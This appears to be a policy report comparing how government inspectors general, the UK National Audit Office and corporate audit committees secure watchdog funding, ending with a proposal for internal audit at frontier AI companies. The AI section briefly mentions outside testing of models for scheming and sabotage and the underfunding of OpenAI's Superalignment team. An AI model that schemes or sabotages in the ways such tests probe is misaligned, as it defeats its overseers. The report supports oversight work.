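The city's original budget apparently provided less than the charter requires. In April 2026 a council committee recommended moving another $408,009 to the office to comply, according to the New Orleans City Council's *Budget/Audit/Board of Review Committee Meeting Summary* (2026). If that brought the office to exactly 0.55% of the fund, it had started the year with just under $4.0 million, or 0.50%.

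The correction came more than three months into the year, which is late for an office that wants to hire, but it came while the city was in a financial crisis. The outgoing mayor, LaToya Cantrell, had proposed cutting every operating budget by 30%, and her successor replaced that plan with selective cuts, according to Axios' *Furloughs, layoffs likely for New Orleans city employees in 2026* (2025). The city still had a hiring freeze in April. Because the formula is in the charter, the inspector general only had to cite it to claim the $408,009. Without the formula, the office would have had to argue for that amount on its merits, against every other department that was short of money.

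The office also had good reason to want money that a mayor could not veto. In March 2026 it was assisting with the criminal prosecution of Cantrell, according to the New Orleans Ethics Review Board's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026). The proposed 30% cut would have applied citywide, so it does not look like retaliation, but a mayor under investigation could easily propose a more targeted cut.

The guarantee covers the office's total budget but not how the office uses it. A later New Orleans City Council summary lists an ordinance to move some of the inspector general's money from general operating costs to personnel. An inspector general who wants to hire an auditor instead of a contractor may therefore still need the council's approval.

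A fixed share also doesn't grow when an office gets more work. The police monitor has its own funding under the charter. In the *ERB Resolution on Proposed Ordinance Granting OIPM Additional Responsibilities* (2022), the Ethics Review Board opposed giving the monitor more investigations unless the city amended the charter to pay for them. By January 2026, federal oversight of the police department was ending. The monitor's staff told the board that they had a post for an auditor but no money to fill it, although auditing was the only job the federal monitors had done that the city's monitor did not. The inspector general conducts audits and planned to assign staff to watch the police, but will have to pay for that work out of the same 0.55%.

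### Chicago: a minimum that depends on the accounting

Chicago's municipal code requires the inspector general's budget to be at least 0.14% of the city's annual appropriations. That total excludes the cost of services to related public bodies, which the city calls sister agencies, and any pension payments above their 2014 level.

The City of Chicago's *2026 Budget Overview* shows how the city calculated the inspector general's minimum budget. The city added its net local budget of $12.72 billion to $3.84 billion in grants, then subtracted $2.28 billion for pensions and about $209,000 for sister agencies. The minimum was 0.14% of the remaining $14.27 billion, or $19,981,310. The inspector general's proposed budget was $14,297,022, but the city counted other costs as well and concluded that it had met the minimum.

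| What the city counted for 2026 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| The inspector general's own budget | $14,297,022 |
| Estimated pensions and other benefits | $6,865,735 |
| Indirect costs | $2,267,313 |
| Less services to sister agencies | −$208,750 |
| Total counted | $23,221,320 |
| Minimum required | $19,981,310 |

The city pays for benefits centrally instead of including them in department budgets. It assigns a share to the inspector general only to test whether the city has met the minimum, as *Departmental budgets fall short of mandatory minimums for city oversight agencies* (2025) explains. The paper is by BGA Policy, the research arm of the Better Government Association, a Chicago watchdog group. In recent years, the indirect costs have included an average of about $340,000 a year from the public library system, and the budget office's staff could not tell BGA Policy what services that covered.

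The city has a reasonable argument for counting benefits. The ordinance refers to "appropriations available to pay for the expenses" of the office, and an auditor's pension is a real expense. But counting benefits greatly weakens the guarantee, because whether the city meets the minimum then depends partly on costs that the inspector general doesn't control. If the city's benefit rate went up by ten percentage points, the amount counted toward the minimum would rise by $1.2 million without the office getting any more auditors.

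It also leaves room for large cuts. The counted total is $3.24 million above the minimum. The city adds about 56 cents in benefits for every dollar of the office's salaries, so cutting a dollar of salary lowers the total by about $1.56. The city could therefore cut about $2.1 million from salaries, or 17%, and still comply.

The formula also counts a shrinking share of the city's budget. The pension deduction removed about 5% of the budget from the base in 2016 and nearly 13% in 2025, according to BGA Policy. It lowered the inspector general's minimum by $3.4 million in 2025 and about $3.2 million in 2026. The Chicago City Council's *Amendment of Municipal Code Section 2-56-010* (2014), a proposal from 18 aldermen for a minimum of 0.1%, already included the deduction, so it wasn't added later to weaken the office. The aldermen may have wanted to keep rising pension bills from inflating the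 inspector general's budget, without expecting those bills to grow so much.

The budget office also subtracts borrowed money and transfers between city funds, which the ordinance doesn't mention. Subtracting transfers makes sense, because otherwise the city would count the same dollar twice. But the documents the budget office gave BGA Policy itemized less than 5% of the $1.6 billion it subtracted for transfers in 2025, so outsiders can't check the figure. The city's whole 2026 budget was $18.67 billion (Cubbage, 2026, *2027 City of Chicago Budget Proposal Overview*). If the budget office had made only the two deductions in the ordinance, the minimum would have been about $22.9 million, $3 million higher than the city's figure.

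The city's treatment of its police oversight office is harder to defend. That office must receive at least 1% of the police department's budget, excluding grants. The city counts benefits in the oversight office's total but leaves them out of the police department's. BGA Policy calculates that the office would have fallen short of the 1% minimum by an average of $2.5 million a year since 2018 if the city had left benefits out of both totals, and by $4.3 million if it had included them in both.

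Chicago's minimum has not prevented cuts to the inspector general either. The mayor's 2023 proposal cut the office's appropriation by 13.1%, from $15.0 million to $13.0 million, according to the Chicago City Council Office of Financial Analysis' *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Recommendation Fact Sheet*. The 2026 budget still gave the office less than it received in 2022, even before adjusting for inflation. It also cut the office's staff from 121 to 118 and reduced its training money. The inspector general explained in the *Statement of the Inspector General to the City Council Committee* that the office had given up those three posts because they happened to be vacant, not because it could do without them.

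BGA Policy found that over a longer period, from 2017 to 2025, the office's budget grew by an average of 8.1% a year, almost as fast as the city's 8.3%. In 2025 only 3.7% of its posts were vacant, compared with 11.2% citywide, so it was at least able to spend its money on staff. The formula may have kept the office from falling behind, but these averages can't show whether it would have fallen behind without one.

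### Palm Beach County: the cities that would not pay

Palm Beach County's formula failed because some of the governments that were supposed to pay refused. In November 2010 voters approved an inspector general for the county and its municipalities, funded by all the governments it would oversee. Cities planned to add a 0.25% charge to their contracts because much of the office's work concerned contracts, according to Boca Magazine. A city that awarded $40 million in contracts would have raised $100,000.

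The county billed all 38 municipalities, and more than a dozen refused to pay. They argued that the charge was an unlawful tax and violated sovereign immunity, a doctrine that protects governments from claims they have not consented to. They also complained that their residents would pay for the inspector general twice, once through county taxes and again through the city.

The trial judge, Catherine Brunson, sided with the county, reasoning that voters had approved the funding along with the office, so city officials had to pay. But in December 2016 the 4th District Court of Appeal (2016) reversed her decision. It concluded that sovereign immunity barred the county from charging the municipalities, even though their own voters had supported the plan.

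By then the dispute had damaged the office. The unpaid bills had reached nearly $5 million, and for years the office struggled to fill posts, carry out audits and follow up tips, Singer reported in the *Coastal Star*, a local newspaper. County commissioners eventually agreed to cover the cities' share temporarily. Keith Davis, a lawyer for some of the towns, told the *Coastal Star*'s Moffett that his clients objected to how the county was funding the office, not to the office itself. That may well be true, but the office still couldn't use the disputed money to hire anyone.

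The case shows that it matters who pays for a watchdog, as well as how much. FHFA's inspector general depends on one agency head to pass on its money, while Palm Beach County's depended on dozens of local governments that it also audited. The county could have avoided this problem by paying the whole cost from its own taxes, which city residents pay too. Its commissioners would have had to agree to a larger bill, which the county ended up paying anyway.

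### The United Kingdom: a different body proposes the budget

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, is protected without a fixed percentage because the government does not decide how much funding the NAO may request. The NAO prepares its own request, called an estimate, and submits it to the Public Accounts Commission, a group of members of Parliament who oversee the NAO and its funding.

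For the financial year that began in April 2026, a different group of MPs, the Public Accounts Committee, first questioned the NAO's leaders in public. In its February 12 letter, *National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27* (2026), the committee wrote that it considered the spending plans appropriate. The Treasury sent its advice to the commission on March 4. The commission held a hearing on April 21, and the NAO's *Main Estimate 2026-27* (2026) went to the House of Commons the next day.

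MPs start from the figure the NAO requests, and the Treasury can advise them that it is too high. Unlike OMB, the Treasury can't replace the request with a lower figure.

The NAO's estimate reached the Commons three weeks after the financial year had started. Parliament covers the gap with an advance, which the NAO also requests separately from the government, according to HM Treasury's *Vote on Account, 2026-27*.

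The process does not seem to have produced an extravagant budget. The National Audit Office's *Estimate memorandum 2026-27* (2026) proposed net spending of £112.9 million, excluding capital, 0.6% more than the year before but 1.5% less after inflation. The NAO expected its income to rise by 12.6%, so it could still spend 3.5% more on audit and assurance work. This shows that an auditor can propose a modest budget when it has to defend the figure to MPs in public, though one year's estimate can't settle the worry about "wish lists" from the 2007 House debate.

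The UK system is close to the standard that national auditors have set for themselves. In 2007, their international body, INTOSAI, adopted the Mexico Declaration on the independence of national audit offices. Under its eighth principle, these offices should have the people, equipment and money they need, and the executive should not control access to those resources. The legislature is responsible for ensuring they are adequate, and an audit office that doesn't have enough should be able to appeal to it directly.

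The declaration is not binding and does not propose a percentage. It also concerns auditors outside the executive branch, such as GAO in the United States, so federal inspectors general don't violate it by working inside agencies. But they would fail most of its test on resources, because OMB can hold back their money and they generally can't appeal to Congress uninvited.

The UK model's main weakness is that it depends on MPs wanting a strong auditor. The governing party usually has a majority in the Commons and could use it to approve a damaging cut as easily as a generous increase. A formula would at least make such a cut harder to present as an ordinary budget decision.

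### Is a fixed share the right amount?

Nobody has a good way to choose the percentage. The Chicago aldermen proposed 0.1% in 2014, and the city later settled on 0.14%. On the 2026 base, those shares come to $14.3 million and $20.0 million. The inspector general's own 2026 budget was almost exactly $14.3 million, so the office has about as much to spend as the 0.1% proposal would provide with honest counting. The office spent 99.3% of its local funding in 2024, which suggests that it had little more than it could use, but most offices will find a use for the money they get.

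Comparing percentages across cities is not very useful because they apply to different parts of the budget. New Orleans guarantees a share almost four times as large as Chicago's, but it applies to one fund rather than nearly the whole budget and yields less than a quarter as much money. A city that applied Chicago's 0.14% to its general fund could end up with a very small office.

Formulas can also cut a watchdog's funding when the need for oversight has not fallen. Early in 2026, New Orleans officials thought the General Fund might come in about $20 million below forecast. A budget smaller by that amount would reduce the inspector general's share by $110,000. Yet a city that is running out of money probably needs more auditing. The inspector general had just reported that the police department's failure to report regularly on its overtime costs had contributed to the budget crisis. A formula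 based on contract spending follows risk a little more closely, but a city could reduce the watchdog's funding by having its own employees do more of the work, even if that work was just as prone to waste.

Annette Guzman, Chicago's budget director, raised a different objection, telling BGA Policy that "budget floors are not a good budget mechanism" because they relieve department heads of the responsibility to economize. That could happen in an office with a generous guarantee, but it poorly describes Chicago's inspector general, who had to give up posts and training in 2026.

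A broader version of Guzman's objection is that elected officials should be free to set priorities each year. A guarantee for one office leaves less money for others, and if every department had one, the council would have little left to decide. But the sums for inspectors general are small. Fully protecting the New Orleans office from a 30% cut would have cost about $1.3 million, less than 0.2% of the General Fund. The council also keeps considerable control over a minimum it sets by ordinance, since it can repeal the ordinance. A charter guarantee is harder to undo, which protects the office better but also makes a badly chosen percentage harder to correct.

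A minimum would work better if it started from the office's previous budget, like the rule suggested for FHFA, but rose with inflation and counted only money the office can spend. That would avoid most of the arguments over the base, and the minimum would not fall when the city's revenue did. The inspector general could still ask the council for more money when the office got new duties, as the NAO asks its commission. The council could vote to shrink an office that had become too large.

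Someone other than the mayor's staff should also check the calculation. In Chicago, the budget office works out the minimum and decides whether the city has met it. BGA Policy recommends checking again once the council has passed the final budget, and adding money if the funding falls short. The city's outside auditor could do the check in a few hours, since it involves fewer than a dozen numbers.

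## How well do company audit committees protect internal audit budgets?

An audit committee can protect internal audit's budget well because a company's board can overrule management and provide the money itself. But little in US law or professional standards requires it to. Securities law guarantees funding for a listed company's external auditor but not for internal audit. Under professional standards, the board should approve internal audit's budget, but a board that ignores them risks little more than a critical report, which usually stays inside the company. In a North American survey in late 2025, fewer than half of audit heads considered their funding mostly or completely sufficient.

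### Who sets the budget?

The head of internal audit usually has two bosses. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey of 373 audit heads, 85% reported "functionally" to an audit committee, board or similar body. That body approves the audit plan and evaluates the audit head. A senior manager usually oversees administrative matters such as expenses and personnel. At publicly traded companies outside finance, that manager is most often the chief financial officer, who also runs some of the activities that internal audit examines.

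The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sets the main professional rules in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. The standards require the audit head to prepare a budget large enough to carry out the audit plan and to ask the board, or its audit committee, to approve it. But they also treat budget approval as one of the administrative processes that internal audit's charter should describe, and they allow the money to sit inside a larger budget that another department manages.

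Management may therefore cut a request before the committee sees it. Suppose an audit head wants $5 million and the chief financial officer puts $4 million in the company's draft budget. The audit head must tell the committee what effect the shortage would have, but the standards on resources don't require anyone to show the committee the original $5 million request. By contrast, the 2008 law requires the President to give Congress the amount an inspector general originally requested.

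### What happens when the money falls short?

The IIA's standards give the audit head, the board and senior management separate duties in a shortfall.

| | Duties when resources fall short |
|---|---|
| Chief audit executive | Judge whether resources are enough for the audit plan, develop a strategy for getting more, and promptly tell the board and senior management what effect the shortage will have |
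| Board or audit committee | Discuss resources with the audit head at least once a year, ask whether limits on resources are restricting the work, consider the effect of a shortage, and work with management on a remedy |
| Senior management | Work with the board to provide enough resources and remedy any shortage |

Only the audit head's duties are firm requirements. The IIA calls the duties of directors and executives "essential conditions", and it has no power over those who ignore them.

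A deep enough budget cut can also count as a threat to internal audit's independence. The standards give the example of a budget too low for internal audit to fulfill the responsibilities in its charter. The audit head must report such problems to the board and confirm internal audit's independence at least once a year. As in government auditing standards, a cut is judged by its effect, regardless of motive.

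If the board or management still refuses to provide enough money, the audit head must explain, with examples, how this will affect the work, and should discuss alternatives. The board, management and the audit head may agree on a substitute, which the audit head must document. If they can't agree, the audit head may conclude that internal audit cannot conform with the standards, and should record the reasons and make them available to an outside assessor. If an individual audit falls short of the standards, its report must also disclose which standards it didn't meet, why, and how this affected the findings.

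An outside assessor must review internal audit, or validate an internal review of it, at least once every five years. The assessor sends the results to the board, which may have refused the money. A board that cuts the budget just after one assessment could wait almost five years for the next. Even then, the standards provide no automatic funding and don't require the company to tell its shareholders.

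The process also depends on the audit head's willingness to argue with management. Under the standards, the board authorizes the audit head's appointment and removal but only gives management "input" on pay and performance reviews. An audit head whose bonus depends on the chief financial officer has a reason to accept the $4 million without objecting.

Even with an approved budget, internal audit may be unable to hire. Under the standards, audit heads are to follow the company's personnel policies, so a company-wide hiring freeze could leave audit posts empty, as the 2025 federal freeze did at inspectors general's offices. The audit head must tell the board if the team is too small to complete the audit plan, but only the board or management can lift the freeze.

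### Which audit funding does the law protect?

The strongest funding guarantee in US securities law covers external auditors. Congress added it to the Securities Exchange Act through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 10A(m)(6) requires a listed company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", for its external auditor and any advisers the committee employs. Management can't overrule the committee on the amount. Stock exchanges must give a company that breaks this rule a chance to fix the problem, and must refuse to list it if it doesn't.

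In 2003 the SEC, the US securities regulator, extended the guarantee to the committee's own administrative expenses. It also asked whether to cap what a committee could spend on auditors and advisers. The overwhelming majority of commenters opposed a cap, and the final rule does not include one.

The guarantee does not cover an in-house audit team. The SEC considered making audit committees responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the internal auditor as well as the external one. Most commenters opposed the idea, though some supported it, and the SEC left internal audit out of the rule.

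That decision is hard to reconcile with the SEC's reasons for protecting the external auditor. The SEC argued that committees and advisers who rely on management for money may be less willing to raise disagreements with it. Internal auditors usually depend on management for their salaries and promotions too, so the argument seems at least as strong for them. The best reason to treat internal auditors differently is that they also work for management, which uses their findings to run the company and has a legitimate interest in what they cost. That interest justifies consulting management about the budget but doesn't justify letting it make the final decision.

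A determined committee can partly get around the gap. If management won't pay for internal audit to examine suspected bribery at a foreign subsidiary, the committee can hire an outside firm as its adviser and make the company pay. It can't hire the company's external auditor for this, because the law bars external auditors from doing internal audit work for their clients. Outside advisers are a poor replacement for permanent staff who know the company, but the threat of an expensive outside investigation may persuade management to fund the work in-house.

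The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) goes further than federal law by requiring listed companies to have an internal audit function. The function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and controls, according to a notice from the SEC (2013). In its manual, NYSE (2016) also tells audit committees to discuss internal audit's responsibilities, budget and staffing when they review the audit with the external auditor. But the manual sets no minimum budget for internal audit, and a committee can discuss the budget without having the power to change it.

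The exchange has also given new companies more time to set up internal audit. Before the 2013 changes, a company needed it by the day it listed. A company now gets one year, and in July 2026 the exchange proposed five, according to PRIA's regulatory explainer *NYSE to Listed Firms* (2026). Under that proposal, a fast-growing company could go without an internal auditor for its first five years on the stock market.

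Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, considered a similar requirement in 2013 but withdrew it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The consulting firm Navigant estimated at the time that 40% of Nasdaq companies worth between $75 million and $250 million had no internal audit function. The IIA called on Congress in April 2026 to modernize Sarbanes-Oxley and define internal audit's role more clearly, judging by a headline in its *CAE Bulletin* (2026).

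Large banks have faced stricter rules. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines for those with at least $50 billion in assets. Under the guidelines, the audit committee approves the audit plan and all decisions about appointing, removing and paying the chief audit executive. Control over pay is a significant addition to the IIA's standards, because it makes it safer for an audit head to tell the committee that management is underfunding the department.

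### Do audit heads have enough money?

The share of audit heads who considered their funding mostly or completely sufficient fell from 53% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, according to the Internal Audit Foundation, which partners with the IIA. The share who considered it insufficient rose from 22% to 30%, and the remaining 25% called it moderately sufficient. Budget cuts also became more common, affecting 19% of internal audit functions, up from 11% a year earlier.

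These are managers' opinions of their own budgets, and most managers would like more money. But that bias was presumably about as strong in 2024, so it can't easily explain an eight-point rise in complaints within a year. The increase in cuts also suggests that budgets really were under pressure.

Reporting to a board isn't enough to prevent shortages. If 85% of audit heads report to a board or committee and only 45% consider their funding mostly sufficient, at least 40% report to a board and still don't consider their funding mostly sufficient. The survey defines functional oversight by the charter, the audit plan and the audit head's evaluation and pay. It doesn't mention the budget, so the 85% figure doesn't show how many boards approve it.

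Internal audit budgets also fared differently at financial firms and other publicly traded companies, even though 95% of audit heads in both groups report functionally to a board or committee. In 2025, 40% of financial firms increased internal audit's budget and 9% cut it, while 25% of the other companies increased it and more than 20% cut it. Regulators' pressure on banks and insurers may explain the difference, or financial firms may have had a better year. The chief financial officer's role may also matter, since audit heads at the nonfinancial companies are especially likely to report to that officer administratively.

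Among audit heads who said their work closely matched company strategy, 59% reported sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those who saw only a partial match. The Internal Audit Foundation suggests that audit heads make the link between their work and strategy more visible, which is sensible advice for winning a budget argument. But management could start to fund the audits it finds useful and neglect those it finds embarrassing, and the survey can't show whether this happens.

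Even a growing budget may leave little for audits of the company's most serious risks. At publicly traded companies outside finance, audit heads planned to spend 34% of their effort on financial reporting, including Sarbanes-Oxley compliance tests, and only 12% on operations. Most also ran the Sarbanes-Oxley program, and nearly half were responsible for fraud investigations. A budget cut is likely to fall mainly on work that isn't required, as at inspectors general's offices.

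Most companies could afford to spend more. In figures that the IIA uses to promote internal audit, 91% of 158 publicly traded companies with an internal audit function spent less than 0.8% of their revenue on it. For a company with $5 billion in sales, that is less than $40 million. The percentage doesn't measure how much a company needs to spend, but when the share is this small, cutting internal audit will rarely rescue a company's finances.

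### Do stronger committees lead to larger budgets?

Internal audit budgets tend to be larger where the audit committee reviews them, but nobody has shown convincingly that the review is the cause. Carcello, Hermanson and Raghunandan found the correlation in *Factors Associated with U.S. Public Companies' Investment in Internal Auditing* (2005). They used a survey of audit heads and publicly available data to compare total internal audit budgets, including outsourced work, at 217 mid-sized US public companies. Budgets were also larger at companies that were bigger, had more debt relative to their size or generated more cash.

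The researchers could account for size and debt, but a board's attitude is much harder to account for. Directors who worry about fraud may both fund internal audit generously and review its budget closely, in which case the review itself may add nothing to the budget. Larger budgets could also prompt more review, because a committee has more reason to review a $10 million budget than a $300,000 one. A committee that reviews a budget also may not have the final say over it.

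Outside events such as the Enron and WorldCom scandals could produce such a link. *Changes in Internal Auditing* (2005), a study that Carcello also worked on, covers 271 mid-sized US public companies around that time. Their internal audit budgets and staff grew markedly, and their heads of internal audit met with the audit committee more often and for longer. The companies most alarmed by the scandals may have increased both the budgets and the meetings, even if the meetings did nothing to secure the money.

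Barua, Rama and Sharma studied 181 companies registered with the SEC in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Investment in Internal Auditing* (2010). Internal audit budgets were larger where the committee met more often, but smaller where it included auditing experts or its members had served longer. Experienced members may need less help from internal audit because they know what to ask management. Alternatively, trouble at a company may lead it to hold more committee meetings, bring in new directors and spend more on auditing.

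If expert committees do rely less on internal audit, the size of the budget is an imperfect measure of how well a committee protects it, because a committee might approve a smaller budget when it is doing some of the checking itself. Checking by the committee would probably work better for reviewing accounts than for inspecting a factory or testing computer security, which part-time directors can't do on their own.

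Other researchers have found a more consistent benefit from good committees. *A Post-SOX Examination of Factors*, a survey of 173 public and private companies by Anderson and colleagues, found larger internal audit teams where audit committee governance was better. Teams were also larger where the audit head had more experience in the organization and where the company used internal audit to train future managers. These trainees may be good auditors, but they could hesitate to criticize a department they hope to join.

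Committees may also influence how internal audit spends its money. In *Serving Two Masters* (2010), Abbott, Parker and Peters surveyed audit heads at large US companies and compared the audit committee's influence over internal audit with management's. Where the committee had relatively more influence, internal audit spent more of its budget on internal controls work. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that protecting the total budget isn't enough if management can still direct the auditors toward other work. A later study, *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, also compared the committee's influence with management's, because auditors who fear reprisal may not question management's financial reporting.

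It is also hard to tell whether good internal audit prevents misconduct, although some evidence suggests it does. Ege (2013) used confidential data to rate the quality of companies' internal audit. Management misconduct was less likely where the rating was higher, even after Ege accounted for the quality of the board, audit committee and external auditor. But Ege found that companies improved internal audit after misconduct came to light, mainly by making the auditors more competent. A company with an excellent internal audit team may therefore have built it in response to a past scandal.

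A better test would follow companies whose audit committees gained the final say over the internal audit budget and compare them with similar companies where management kept it. A change required by law would be especially useful, because the companies would not have chosen it. The SEC could have made such a test possible in 2003 by extending its rule to internal auditors.

### How does an audit head's position compare with an inspector general's?

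An audit head with a supportive committee can get money much faster than an inspector general with supporters in Congress. More than half of the audit committees in the Internal Audit Foundation survey met more than four times a year, and 89% of audit heads had attended every meeting. If the board has given the committee authority over the budget, the committee can approve more money at its next meeting, while an inspector general has to wait for Congress to pass a law.

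But an audit committee is part of the company that internal audit examines, and its members share responsibility for the company's results. If they don't want to hear bad news, the audit head can appeal to the full board but to few others. An inspector general can seek allies in both houses of Congress and both parties, and CIGIE had some in each when OMB withheld its money.

Companies also seldom disclose shortfalls. Ege noted in 2013 that regulators did not require companies to disclose anything about the quality of internal audit, although they imposed many requirements on boards and external auditors. Shareholders of a listed company usually can't see how much internal audit requested, management proposed or the committee approved. Outsiders can't check companies as Senate staff checked the fiscal 2019 budget, by looking in it for the inspectors general's requests. Researchers have to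 rely on surveys and confidential data, which is one reason the evidence on audit committees is limited.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an audit head can speak more frankly about which parts of the company nobody is checking if dishonest employees and hackers can't read the warning. But a company could safely publish the total budget that internal audit requested, the total the committee approved and the number of vacant posts. Publishing these figures might not secure more money, judging by the inspectors general's experience, but it would give shareholders a reason to question the directors who approved a severe cut.

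## What would an AI company's audit committee have to guarantee?

Besides money, the committee would have to guarantee its audit unit computing power, access to unreleased models and the right to hire. Management controls most of these, and the unit can't buy them elsewhere. A general promise of resources isn't enough. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems, but the team leading that research reportedly received only a small part of that amount.

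### What would the unit need?

What an audit committee would have to guarantee depends on what the company's auditors examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible work into three levels. Governance audits examine who makes decisions, such as whether the board properly oversees the release of a new model. They cost the least because they rely mainly on interviews and documents. System audits test the controls around a model, such as who can copy it and whether anyone notices misuse, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work. Model audits examine the model's own behavior and the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. They cost the most because they require scarce AI safety specialists, equipment for running tests, and repeated testing as models and attacks change.

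Paying only for the cheap audits would be risky. An auditor who read only the credit bureau Equifax's policies in 2017 might have found little wrong. The company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

Money helps the audit unit most directly by letting it hire staff. Few people know both AI and auditing, so the unit would have to compete for them, probably against the company's own research teams. The form of their pay matters as well as the amount, because auditors who hold a lot of company stock could lose money if their findings delay a major release. The terms on which they leave matter too. In 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it publicly. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the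 clause and was changing its exit paperwork.

Computing power is harder to buy. To test an unreleased model, auditors have to run it many times on specialized chips. A unit with money could rent chips from a cloud provider, but it probably couldn't run the model there, because the company has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft. The unit therefore needs time on the company's own secure chips.

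It also needs to see how the company operates in practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that auditors who read only written procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but need interviews, incident records and system logs to judge whether it works. Without enough access, they can offer only "limited" assurance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied on documents alone when it reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss-120b, so it could recommend changes to the methods but could not check the results by testing the model itself. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, got temporary access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models when it tested them for scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden goals. An internal unit should get at least as much access as Apollo did, since its staff already work behind the company's security controls.

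Finally, the unit needs other employees' time. Engineers may have to set up a model for testing and explain the logs. Delays matter because AI companies work quickly. By one count that Gomez and colleagues cite, major models came out about every 110 days, while a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. A unit that waited eight weeks for access and then spent eight weeks on an audit would finish after 112 days, when the next model might already be out.

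Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent audit head who brings in specialists as needed and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A young AI company could do the same, although it would have to share more dangerous secrets with the outside firm than a bank does.

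### Do AI companies have internal audit?

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* for a unit that reports to the board, partly because of conflicts of interest. The people who test a model are often the people who built it, and they may play down worrying results because they want to release it. Part-time directors also depend on executives for information. Schuett suggests that internal audit could check the company's tests and security, take reports from whistleblowers, and find out whether the company follows its own safety framework. Checking compliance with the framework could be especially sensitive because some frameworks include promises to pause development if safety measures are inadequate.

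When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function, based on public information, though some might have had one without disclosing it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that developers were paying for outside tests of particular models and for security certifications. There was little evidence that anyone was checking a whole company's governance or its compliance with its safety framework.

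Some developers have teams that do related work. Anthropic has a team whose job is to demonstrate how the company's safety methods could fail. In 2025 the company also paired its own analysis of whether its models might commit sabotage with an outside review by METR. These checks are useful, but the team's work counts as internal audit in Schuett's sense only if the team is independent of senior management and reports to the board.

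Becoming a public company won't necessarily change this. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, which has no internal audit requirement like the New York Stock Exchange's.

Schuett warns that senior managers may gain informal influence over internal audit, and that commercial pressure may lead companies to rush audits. Both problems would be worse if those managers also decided how many auditors and chips the audit unit gets. Schuett doesn't propose a budget for the unit or a way to protect one.

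### What does the EU's code require?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to guaranteeing resources. Companies can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The chapter's drafters assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

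Under Commitment 8, a company must make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and the board or an equivalent body must receive the results. That body must also oversee whether the people responsible for managing systemic risk are given appropriate resources. The code lists staff, information and computing power as well as money, so money alone isn't enough.

But the code sets no minimum amounts, and companies don't have to create an internal audit unit. The word "appropriate" also leaves a lot to the company's judgment, much as "reasonable costs" did in the dispute over the budget of FHFA's inspector general.

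A company could make its commitment more precise in its own safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for a hypothetical developer, includes a section called "Allocation of appropriate resources". Such a section would be a natural place to state what resources the audit unit will receive and who can withdraw them.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge?

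In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over four years it would spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount. It received much less through OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes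 been "struggling for compute".

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Even that might not have broken the promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. An allocation of 1% to 2% in the first year would break the first two versions but not the third. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute" to the research, so it could have counted other teams' computing power toward the total.

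Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's computing power, because it was fixed at 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

The team also depended heavily on Sutskever, the only person with enough influence to secure its computing power, according to Kahn's sources. He joined the board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Several sources said the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the beginning.

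OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its members into the wider research organization. According to Fortune (2024), at least eight other researchers had left by late August, including cofounder John Schulman. Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

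In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in the reorganization but thought critics were right to be skeptical. Researchers may well do more useful work near the people who build the models. An audit unit, however, has to be separate from the teams it examines. It would also need far less computing power than Superalignment was promised, so meeting its requests would be cheaper. But managers might be more tempted to refuse them, because an audit can delay a product.

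### What should a resource charter contain?

The board could adopt a short charter that gives the audit committee control over the unit's resources. Each clause in the table addresses a problem inspectors general have had.

| Clause | What the charter would require | What went wrong in government |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approval | The committee sets the unit's budget and its head's pay after consulting management | FHFA's director controlled the budget of the office that audits his agency |
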